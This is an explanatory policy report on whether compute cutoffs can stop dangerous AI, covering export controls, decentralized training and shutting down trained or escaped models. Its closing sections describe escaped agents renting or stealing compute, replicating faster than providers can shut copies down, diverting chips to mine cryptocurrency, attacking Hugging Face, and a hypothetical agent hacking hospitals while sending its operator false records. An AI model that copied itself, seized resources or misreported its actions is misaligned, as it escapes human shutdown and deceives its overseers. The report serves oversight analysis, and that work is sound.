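The total is about 14% of the world's compute. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure, because Epoch AI counts only the legal imports and Huawei's chips, which come to just under 6%. A second ChinaTalk writer also arrived at roughly 2.8 million by estimating what Chinese models would need for training and everyday use. The smuggled share may be too low, because Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, or about 1.35 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of compute to power in OpenAI's data centers.

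Huawei's chips provide more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. Its Ascend 910C is rated at about three-quarters the speed of an H100, so a run on 500,000 H100-equivalents would take all 650,000 of the 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts. Repeating the largest known run, which used 160,000 H100-equivalents, would take about 208,000 910Cs.

Those are rated speeds, and ChinaTalk calls it an open question how good Huawei's chips and software are. Chinese chips also need more electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China at about 11% of world AI compute measured in gigawatts, but only 5% in H100-equivalents.

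Chinese developers' choices are some evidence of how well Chinese chips train large models. Alibaba designs AI chips, yet TechSpot reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were moving training offshore, where they could use Nvidia's. This doesn't prove that Chinese chips can't train a frontier model, since Alibaba may have been unable to get enough of them or unwilling to rewrite its software.

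A refused foreign developer would probably find little spare capacity in China. Companies there received about 4 million AI cards in 2025, of which Chinese firms made 1.65 million and Huawei alone about 812,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder. But *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT, describes compute in China as scarce. In a survey of 60 Chinese executives reported by Fortune (2026), 80% said their infrastructure spending was over budget, mostly because of AI. The million H100-equivalents rented abroad also suggest scarcity, since a company with idle machines at home would have little reason to rent more in Malaysia unless it wanted better chips.

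Legal imports could ease the shortage. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used to presume it would deny licenses to ship certain advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The rule, as printed in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount that goes to American customers, and it requires the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. ChinaTalk left orders for these chips out of its count because nobody had confirmed them.

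### Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

According to Europe 2031, Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute and should reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for either run. But this compute is spread over many sites, and Europe 2031 projects gigawatt-scale clusters in France and Portugal only for 2031. American companies also use some of the existing capacity, such as Nscale's site in Portugal.

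The largest capacity figures for the Gulf are for announced projects. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of projects in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, but says they may be more likely to fall through than projects in the US or Europe. G42's large site in the Emirates is for OpenAI.

More compute already seems to be running in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk attributes the largest part of China's rented compute to projects in the region by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. A developer repeating the largest known training run might find a host there, since the DayOne site in Malaysia is large enough. But all the sites known to hold 500,000 H100-equivalents belong to American companies.

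### What Chinese companies did when the US denied them chips

Export controls on China are the longest test so far of what determined developers do when denied compute. In October 2022, the US restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and other fast chips. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese customers bought about 237,500 in a year, before the US restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which could do arithmetic about 15% as fast as its best chip at the time but was well suited to inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million before those sales stopped in April 2025.

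Renting gave Chinese companies access to the best chips, because a data center operator in a permitted country could buy the chips and sell access to a Chinese customer. The companies' own foreign subsidiaries had needed a license to buy advanced chips since 2023, as BIS guidance confirmed in May 2026 (summarized by Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't get the hardware.

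Renting increased the compute available to Chinese companies by about 56% over what they had in China, which is close to IAPS's estimate of at least 60% for 2026. That is a lot of displacement, but it didn't make up for the controls. The whole Chinese industry was renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad at a time when Anthropic alone was using 1.19 million. Even with its own chips, legal imports and smuggled ones added, China had slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic together. (American labs also had more money to spend, so the controls don't explain the whole gap.)

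Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented machines for large training runs, because the chips that have to exchange data can all be in the same building in Johor while the engineers work from Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that the companies could do this, because of the delay in sending data so far. A reader who commented on the article disagreed for a similar reason and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The offshore training that TechSpot reported also counts against ChinaTalk's view.

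The delay is harder to measure because Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips for most of 2022 to 2025, so they never had to move everything at once. By 2026, they were pursuing new hardware quickly. After Nvidia announced its Rubin systems that January and named only American customers, Chinese companies began negotiating to rent Rubin machines in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware.

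The controls also left the US government knowing little about where the work had gone. ChinaTalk asked the four major American clouds what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk's own estimate of rented compute ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and it considers neoclouds the least understood part. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

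All this supports the displacement view, with the large qualification that renting was legal for four years. Parekh (2026), *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, a technology industry newsletter, argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons. A government that believed a project could cause a catastrophe would presumably not leave that project such an easy alternative.

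### The law on remote access

American export law long treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country but does not explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a release from Senator Dave McCormick's office. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

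The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would amend the 2018 export control law to "provide for control of remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). BIS could then require licenses for remote access and penalize violations, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026.

The Act is not yet law. McCormick and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the Act in July as still moving through Congress, and in early December Nanos and colleagues listed it among legislation still to come. IAPS objects that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

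BIS went ahead without the Act. Its November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The rule mainly controls the chips, which indirectly restricts renting them. It applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a chip knowing it will go into such a data center, and it also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

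The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. For H100s working with 8-bit numbers, that gives:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

At that size, a cluster would need more than 50 years to repeat the largest known training run. Operators of linked data centers have to count their sites together, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if it had no part in the original sale. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. A provider that relies on this exemption will need some idea of what its customer is running.

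Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions." The threat concerns future chips because the US can't switch off the ones a foreign cloud already has. A cloud could keep a Chinese customer and give up the next generation of American chips, but few businesses would want to.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are filed, so they can expand in those countries more easily than local clouds can. If that continues, American companies will control more of the compute there, and US orders apply to those companies directly.

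The rule's legal basis could be challenged. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about earlier rental deals are contestable, and IAPS argues that BIS needs the Act to secure its authority over cloud compute.

### The first weeks of the rule

Chinese companies had been rushing to secure computing capacity abroad before the US acted, according to *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026). After the rule came out, suppliers went further than it required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule would have allowed several hundred chips' worth without a license.

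SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published *No Red Flags*, reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused related loans. It counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (2026).

Suppliers and lenders evidently responded within weeks to a rule that threatened their business. This is good evidence that governments can exert control through the companies that provide chips and money. But delayed orders mostly affect future capacity, and the deadline for existing data centers has not passed. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train in China and run inference abroad. If they do, the rule would move some of the most important work to China, where Washington has the least control.

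### Who could use these machines

| Where the machines are | Who can order a cutoff | Known capacity | Refused Western developer | Refused Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-run data center abroad | The US and the host country | No separate total | Yes, unless the US orders all American companies to refuse | Only below the threshold, without a US license |
| Foreign-owned cloud with American-designed chips | The host country; the US indirectly, through chip supply | DayOne's site has 280,000 H100-equivalents, but their owner is not public | Perhaps for a run on 160,000 | Above the threshold, only if the operator has a license or risks losing future chips |
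| Cloud in China | China | About 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the whole country at the end of 2025, mostly in use | Only if China allows it and finds the chips | Yes, unless China refuses |

The November rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it would not stop a Californian lab from renting in Malaysia. BIS might be able to block such rentals through a condition on the licenses that Malaysian clouds now need for new chips. It has already similarly required Chinese buyers to screen remote users. For chips already in Malaysia, the US would have to threaten to withhold future chips from the operator or persuade the Malaysian government to act.

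A Western lab that rented from a Chinese cloud would probably have to adapt its software to Huawei's chips and compete with Chinese companies for them. It would also have to put its model weights on machines under another government's control. A commercial lab with American investors and customers would be very unlikely to accept this.

If the Chinese and American governments both wanted to stop a Chinese project, it would have very few places to train a frontier model. Beijing could close the domestic clouds to it, and the American rule would restrict its access almost everywhere else.

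None of this would do much to stop an escaped AI agent or a small group that has a model's weights, because a few rented chips are far below the threshold.

### Whether a foreign government would refuse too

A foreign government might also turn away a project it considered dangerous. Malaysia would be at risk along with everyone else if an AI system escaped from a data center in Johor. No government has much to gain from hosting a criminal group or an escaped agent, and the Chinese government could order a Chinese cloud to shut either one down.

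A frontier lab is more attractive to a host country, because it brings money, skilled staff and possibly a model that the country's own companies can't yet build. The host government would also have to believe the warning. BIS justified its November rule as a way to protect national security and American leadership in technology. If the US government then told Beijing that an American project was too dangerous to host, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect Washington of trying to keep a valuable model from them. To persuade them, the US might have to share details of the model that it would rather keep secret.

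Washington has more influence over smaller countries than over China. Commerce has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or sanctions on particular companies, according to Stan. Similar threats might persuade Malaysia or the Emirates to refuse a project even if they doubted it was dangerous, because their data centers depend on American chips. China already makes many of its own chips, so it would have less to lose by ignoring such threats.

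## Training across many small or scattered machines

A developer that can't get access to a large data center might turn to decentralized training, using home computers, machines rented from small companies, or several mid-sized data centers at once. Ordinary training is impractically slow on scattered machines. Since 2023, however, researchers have found ways to train with far less communication between machines, and several groups have used these methods to train models in public.

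### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Chips that train a model together have to combine their results at every step. If each group of chips keeps its own copy of the model, the groups exchange a set of corrections about as large as the model itself. Links inside a data center carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Internet connections between contributors' machines carry hundreds of megabits a second, hundreds or thousands of times slower.

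Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, each exchange would take about eight days. The training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take roughly 5,000 years.

### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone for many steps. It then shares the total change in its weights, and all the sites continue from the average. According to Epoch AI, sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Later versions reduce the amount of data each site sends by rounding the numbers and sending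 only the largest changes. Each site saves what it left out and adds it to later messages.

Take a model with 10 billion weights and a site that needs 10 seconds for each step. At 32 bits per weight, a full set of corrections is 320 gigabits. Uploading it at 100 megabits a second takes:

320 × 10^9 ÷ 10^8 = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes

If the site uploads after every step, 500 steps take more than 18 days, nearly all of it spent waiting. If it uploads once, after the 500th step, and rounds each number to 4 bits, the same steps take an hour and a half, with 83 minutes of calculation and 7 minutes of uploading.

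The copies of the model diverge while the sites train separately, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site to reach the same quality.

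DiLoCo also requires each site to hold a full copy of the model, so home computers can't use it to train large models. Some developers instead split the model's layers among machines, and each machine constantly passes its results to the next. This works over the internet only with heavy compression. Avraham and colleagues compressed the data about a hundredfold.

### The largest public runs

Startups that want to loosen the big companies' hold on AI have run most of the public experiments. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and Nous Research trained Consilience in 2025. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run by Covenant AI, whose network was also known as Templar. Two newer projects split the model among machines: Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained, and a run by the startup Macrocosmos, which Cruz describes in *Orion-100B*.

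Most of the totals below come from a standard rule that training takes about 6 operations per weight for each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the training data.

| Model | Weights | Operations | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 33% on the MMLU exam |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Machines from approved contributors | 24% on MMLU |
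| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | About 17 groups of 8 B200s at a time | 67% on MMLU |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 rented A100s | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips | Nearly matched a run in one data center |

MMLU questions each have four answer choices, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B slightly beat Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2 70B. In the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark thought people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

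Each of Covenant's contributors needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz. Each group of chips trained alone for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were calculating 94.5% of the time. The contributors probably had fast connections too, although *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, says they used home internet. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second, but at that speed a contributor would need about ten minutes to fetch everyone else's updates. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied to each of the eight chips.

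Orion-100B is bigger than Covenant-72B only in its number of weights. Macrocosmos stopped training it after 1.1 billion tokens because of cost. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed nearly four years to train on as much data as Covenant-72B.

For comparison, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an academic run on donated chips. The run uses 11 racks of Nvidia GB200s (792 chips) for about three months and will take 2.7 × 10^24 operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). One donation of ordinary data center equipment therefore provides more than five times the compute of the largest decentralized run.

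### Whether the gap is closing

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, the largest training run whose size is known. If the largest run today uses nearly 5 × 10^27 operations, as the trend suggests, Covenant-72B used about a ten-thousandth as much.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. It calculated that decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years if both rates held. The twentyfold rate has not held so far. At that rate, someone would have completed a run of about 10^25 operations by now, but Covenant-72B is still within the range that Epoch AI gave for runs up to 2025.

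A single big run could restore the trend. In April 2026, the people who had taken over Covenant's network planned to train a model with a trillion weights in May, according to BlockEden.xyz. The network later published a model with 10 billion, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. If twentyfold growth resumed today, closing a gap of 10,000 would take:

log(10,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 6.6 years

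Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. It considers the technical obstacles less serious, because developers have not yet combined many of the known ways to save bandwidth.

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs, and some dangerous models may never have needed much. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took less compute than Covenant-72B. But a developer can rent 17 eight-chip machines from a single neocloud, so for a model of that size, spreading the training across scattered machines mainly helps if every provider has refused to rent to the developer.

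### Volunteers' machines

Pluralis-8B is the best public test of training a language model on ordinary people's computers. Avraham and colleagues' figures imply that the machines connected at any time had a combined raw speed of about 40 H100s. The network was 63% as efficient as a data center would have been, so it did the work of roughly 25 H100s. To replace a cluster of 160,000 H100-equivalents, a developer would need more than 6,000 times as many machines, even if efficiency didn't fall further with scale.

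Volunteers have assembled much larger networks for other purposes. Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, a twenty-fifth the size of Grok 4's. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) against translating these figures directly to AI training, because simulating proteins is very different work.

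Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Each machine can do this alone and needs a fresh copy of the weights only from time to time. Prime Intellect used more than 800 such machines to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights. For a smaller model, Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* puts each new copy at 9 gigabytes before compression, or about ten minutes' download over a typical home connection.

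INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues say the decentralized training may not be the reason. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. Even so, a small group with a model's weights could use decentralized training to modify the model after losing its cloud account. An escaped AI agent with access to enough machines might be able to do the same.

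### Rented machines

Rental marketplaces connect people who need chips with owners who have spare ones. One marketplace, Gensyn, reported capacity equal to more than 5,000 H100s on the day it opened in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. If one customer could rent all of it for 90 days and use it as efficiently as a data center, the training run would total about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is over 30 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B but about 3% of that used to train Grok 4.

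Scattered chips also may not be cheap. Macrocosmos paid about $1.25 an hour for each A100. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so matching one H100 cost nearly $4 an hour, about twice the rough figure for OpenAI's contracts. Orion-100B also trained only about 65% as fast as it would have in one data center. At that price and speed, repeating the Grok 4 run would cost about $2 billion, roughly three times the earlier estimate for a single cluster. Cruz expects to save money by using older chips and machines whose owners can reclaim them at short notice.

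A network that pays contributors can attract much more hardware than one that relies on volunteers. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, which it thinks would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site and a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. But a training network would have to pay contributors enough to compete with everyone else who wants the chips.

The owner of a rented machine can still refuse the customer. Macrocosmos used only five data centers, all in the US, so an order to a handful of companies could have ended its training run. Kryś and colleagues worry that a customer could spread one run across several providers, which would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information.

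### Large sites joined together

A company with several big data centers can run its own fiber between them, so it may not need to save bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, spread across 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of cable in the eastern US. The chips would spend about five seconds on each step, and the sites would exchange full corrections in under a quarter of a second. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

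Training across separate data centers already works to some extent. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several data center buildings close to each other, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt, because joining sites requires more permits and engineering and creates more points of failure.

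Low-communication methods remove the need for special cables. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) announced a version designed for distant data centers. It needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth across eight data centers, compared with 198 for ordinary training, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept 88% of its efficiency, compared with 27% for standard methods. Google is looking for ways to use idle chips across its global network, according to *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026).

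Google could therefore very probably host a run on 500,000 H100-equivalents, even though its largest known site is too small on its own. CoreWeave is a weaker candidate, because its chips are spread over 51 data centers. If the loss of quality grows at the rate Epoch AI estimates for DiLoCo, a run across all 51 would need more than twice the usual compute.

Linking data centers lets their existing owners host larger training runs, but it doesn't add new hosts. If Google refuses a customer, the customer loses access to all of Google's sites. The technique helps a developer that owns its data centers more, since closing its largest site would no longer stop a frontier run. It could also help a state-backed developer in a country like China combine domestic chips when no single site has enough of them.

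### Whether anyone could switch off a scattered run

Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralized training could leave powerful AI with no way to shut it off. Today, a government can order the owners of large clusters to stop running a model, even one whose weights are public. In a true peer-to-peer network, machines find one another, check one another's work and take over from any that drop out. No company runs the network, so a government has nobody to send an order to. Closing a few sites would slow the training without ending it. The same problem applies to running finished models on such networks.

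No training network was fully decentralized when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the 2026 runs still had obvious weak points. Covenant's contributors exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American cloud company that could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts. Pluralis controlled who could join its network through a single service that issued temporary credentials. A court could have ordered Pluralis to stop renewing them.

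Covenant AI stopped operating its network in April 2026, when it quit Bittensor, the blockchain that coordinated the network's contributors. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that Covenant AI's founder accused one of Bittensor's co-founders of controlling the whole system. If he was right, a government could have sent that co-founder an order. But contributors restarted the network from its public code, according to BlockEden.xyz, so removing one company was not enough to end it.

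Unreliable machines are becoming less of an obstacle. Pluralis-8B kept training while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. Hostile participants may be harder to handle. When Macrocosmos opened its first network to the public in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately.

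Memory limits may also become less effective over time. Barnett's proposed cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters would work best against methods like Covenant's, in which every site holds the whole model, and less well against Pluralis's, in which each machine holds only a slice.

Secrecy is probably the hardest thing for a large network to achieve. Pluralis published a live dashboard showing the number of machines, their status and their locations around the world. A secret project couldn't publicize itself like this and would have to recruit only people it trusted, so it would have far fewer machines. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a scattered training run, though he expects skilled operators might disguise them. He would also have intelligence agencies search for such runs. An agency could join any network that accepts anyone with a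 suitable chip.

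## Stopping a model that is already trained

A lab that loses its cloud account just after training a model is much better off than one that loses it halfway through. If the first lab kept a copy of the weights, it can run the model on a few chips. Whether a cutoff can still prevent a dangerous use depends largely on how many copies of the model that use requires.

### From one copy to a mass service

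The chips that run a model have to hold all its weights in memory. Barnett puts the weights of the best open models at about 1 terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 chips

H100s usually come in machines of eight, so one copy takes two machines, or 16 chips, with some memory left for the text the model is working on. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200s would also be enough. Together they would cost about $440,000 a year at about $50 an hour, the price Cruz gives for Covenant's contributors. Closed models may be larger, and a 5-terabyte model would need at least eight H100 machines.

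One copy can do many jobs at once. Suppose that 16 H100s produce 10,000 tokens a second between them, and that an AI agent working without a break uses 50. One copy can then run 200 agents. For a mass service, suppose that 100 million people a day each ask for 10 answers of 1,000 tokens, and that demand peaks at twice the average. At the peak, the service has to produce:

2 × 100,000,000 × 10 × 1,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23 million tokens a second

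| Use | Copies | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 agents | 1 | 16 |
| 1,200 agents | 6 | 96 |
| 100,000 agents | 500 | 8,000 |
| A service for 100 million people a day | 2,300 | 37,000 |

The assumed speeds could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because long documents slow a model down and newer chips speed it up. Real services can also be much bigger than the one in the last row. If OpenAI was still dividing its compute evenly at the end of 2025, it was using about 870,000 H100-equivalents to answer customers' requests.

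### Closing a mass service

A company that serves a model to 100 million people a day needs large data centers, and their owners can disconnect it in minutes. The company could restore the service bit by bit elsewhere, since the copies of the model don't all have to run in one place. But with a tenth of its original chips, it could serve only about a tenth of its users, or give everyone much shorter answers.

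The case for the backstop view is strongest when the danger comes from people using the service. If a model is manipulating the people who talk to it, or if millions of customers' agents share the same dangerous fault, closing the service removes most of the danger even though the weights still exist.

Shutting down a service also hurts everyone who was using it harmlessly. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organizations to plan for one. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as people depend more on AI. Officials who would close a service today might hesitate in a few years if hospitals by then can't schedule patients without it.

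### Harm that takes only a few copies

A gang that hacks companies, or a group that wants help designing a biological weapon, might need only one copy of the model, running on 16 AI chips in two machines. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would make more than a million such sets. A cloud provider that knew about the group could close its account, but a customer renting two machines looks like any small business unless the provider inspects its code or data. The group could also buy two machines instead of renting them.

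Even if governments could monitor clusters this small, they would have to detect forbidden work, such as weapons development, or verify that the chips ran only approved models, as Barnett points out. (A group making a weapon also needs materials and a laboratory, which authorities may be able to deny it.)

### Automated AI research

A cutoff is more useful when the danger depends on running many copies of the model. Suppose a lab uses 160,000 H100s to train a model that can do AI research, then runs the model on the same cluster. The cluster can hold 10,000 copies, each running 200 agents at once, for a total of 2 million agents working day and night. If the lab's cloud providers cut it off and it can find only 160 chips elsewhere, it can run 10 copies, or 2,000 agents.

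That is still a large research staff, but running the agents would take all 160 chips and leave none for experiments. OpenAI's research took about half its compute in 2025, so experiments are a large part of the work. The lab would still have its model but would have lost most of its ability to use it for research.

A cutoff might also limit *inference scaling*, in which a developer gets better results from a model by using more computing power on each problem. Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of this extra computing, only large clusters may be able to provide it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

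Better methods would gradually weaken these limits. The estimates that Barnett cites have the training compute needed for a given level of ability falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A lab with a thousandth of its former chips could then train a model as good as its old one after:

log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3 years at the slow rate

log(1,000) ÷ log(60) ≈ 1.7 years at the fast rate

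Research agents might find better methods sooner, especially if some of the work is mathematical and needs few experiments. But the same methods also help whoever still has a large cluster. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expected the biggest spenders on compute to keep discovering dangerous abilities first, and everyone else to follow later. They concluded that overseeing those companies would address the worst risks "at least for a time".

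Rules written for large training runs may still allow a lot of automated research. The November rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers applies only at about 760 H100s and above, and that many chips could run 47 copies of a 1-terabyte model and more than 9,000 agents.

### Published and stolen weights

Pilz and colleagues write that publishing a model's weights irreversibly ends the developer's control over it. Other companies can then offer the model as a service. For example, *FM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models manage a business over long periods, ran five Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, through the American hosting company Together. If Together dropped one of these models, customers could look for another host. If every large host refused to offer it, people could still run it on their own machines, but nobody could easily offer it to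 100 million users.

Open models may soon match even a perfectly secured closed model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in December 2025 that open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to the trade association techUK. If the danger comes from a model's capabilities, shutting down a closed model may therefore delay the danger by less than a year. A shutdown achieves more if the danger comes from a fault in that one model, such as a tendency to deceive its operators, because the next open model may not have that fault.

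Theft is harder to assess because the number of copies may be unknown. Barnett thinks that if only a small group has the weights, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, though the authorities could hardly be sure they had succeeded. Copying 1 terabyte takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. A company that watches its outgoing traffic would probably notice the slow transfer, but the fast one could finish before anyone reads the alert.

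In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the main model involved. A Substack post titled *…but have the weights left the server?* complained that nobody had demanded evidence that no rogue copy was still at large, and asked AI companies to give independent experts as much evidence as they could. Records of outgoing traffic would help, but they can't rule out that a copy left by an unrecorded route.

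### An escaped agent as a customer

An escaped AI agent has to rent machines, steal them or find someone to supply them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that support themselves financially, lists compute, storage, transaction fees and inference among their costs. If an agent pays for inference on a model that somebody else hosts, the host can stop it by closing one account, unless the agent can switch to another model. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on a model host, but it needs much more hardware.

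The rent may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Renting eight B200s for a total of $50 an hour costs $1,200 a day. If the chips can run 200 agents, each agent has to earn $6 a day to cover the rent, which is very little for a system that can write software. An agent could also make money through crime, or use chips without paying for them. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

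Passing identity checks is probably harder for an AI agent. It is not a legal person and can't easily open a bank account, so *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that it would depend on sellers that accept cryptocurrency. Know-your-customer rules could therefore hinder an escaped agent more than a large lab, whose identity every provider already knows. Even strict checks would fail if a person rented the machines on the agent's behalf.

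An agent might not need its own cloud account. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that a mid-sized company builds for commercial hacking work. The company licenses the underlying model and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, while sending the company false records of what it is doing. The data center's customer is verified and pays its bills, so an identity check would find nothing wrong.

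Providers would also have to keep up with an agent that copied itself. Suppose that each copy earns enough to start another every r days, and that providers find and shut down each copy after s days on average. The number of copies then changes each day by a proportion of:

1/r − 1/s

If each copy starts another every 20 days and lasts 10 days, the number of copies halves about every two weeks. If each lasts 40 days, the number doubles about every four weeks. Providers could therefore stop the model without finding every copy at once, if they found copies faster than new ones started. A growing population is also easier to notice, because it rents more machines and needs more income. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power probably won't work against an agent that can move faster than authorities can find it and issue an order.

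### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

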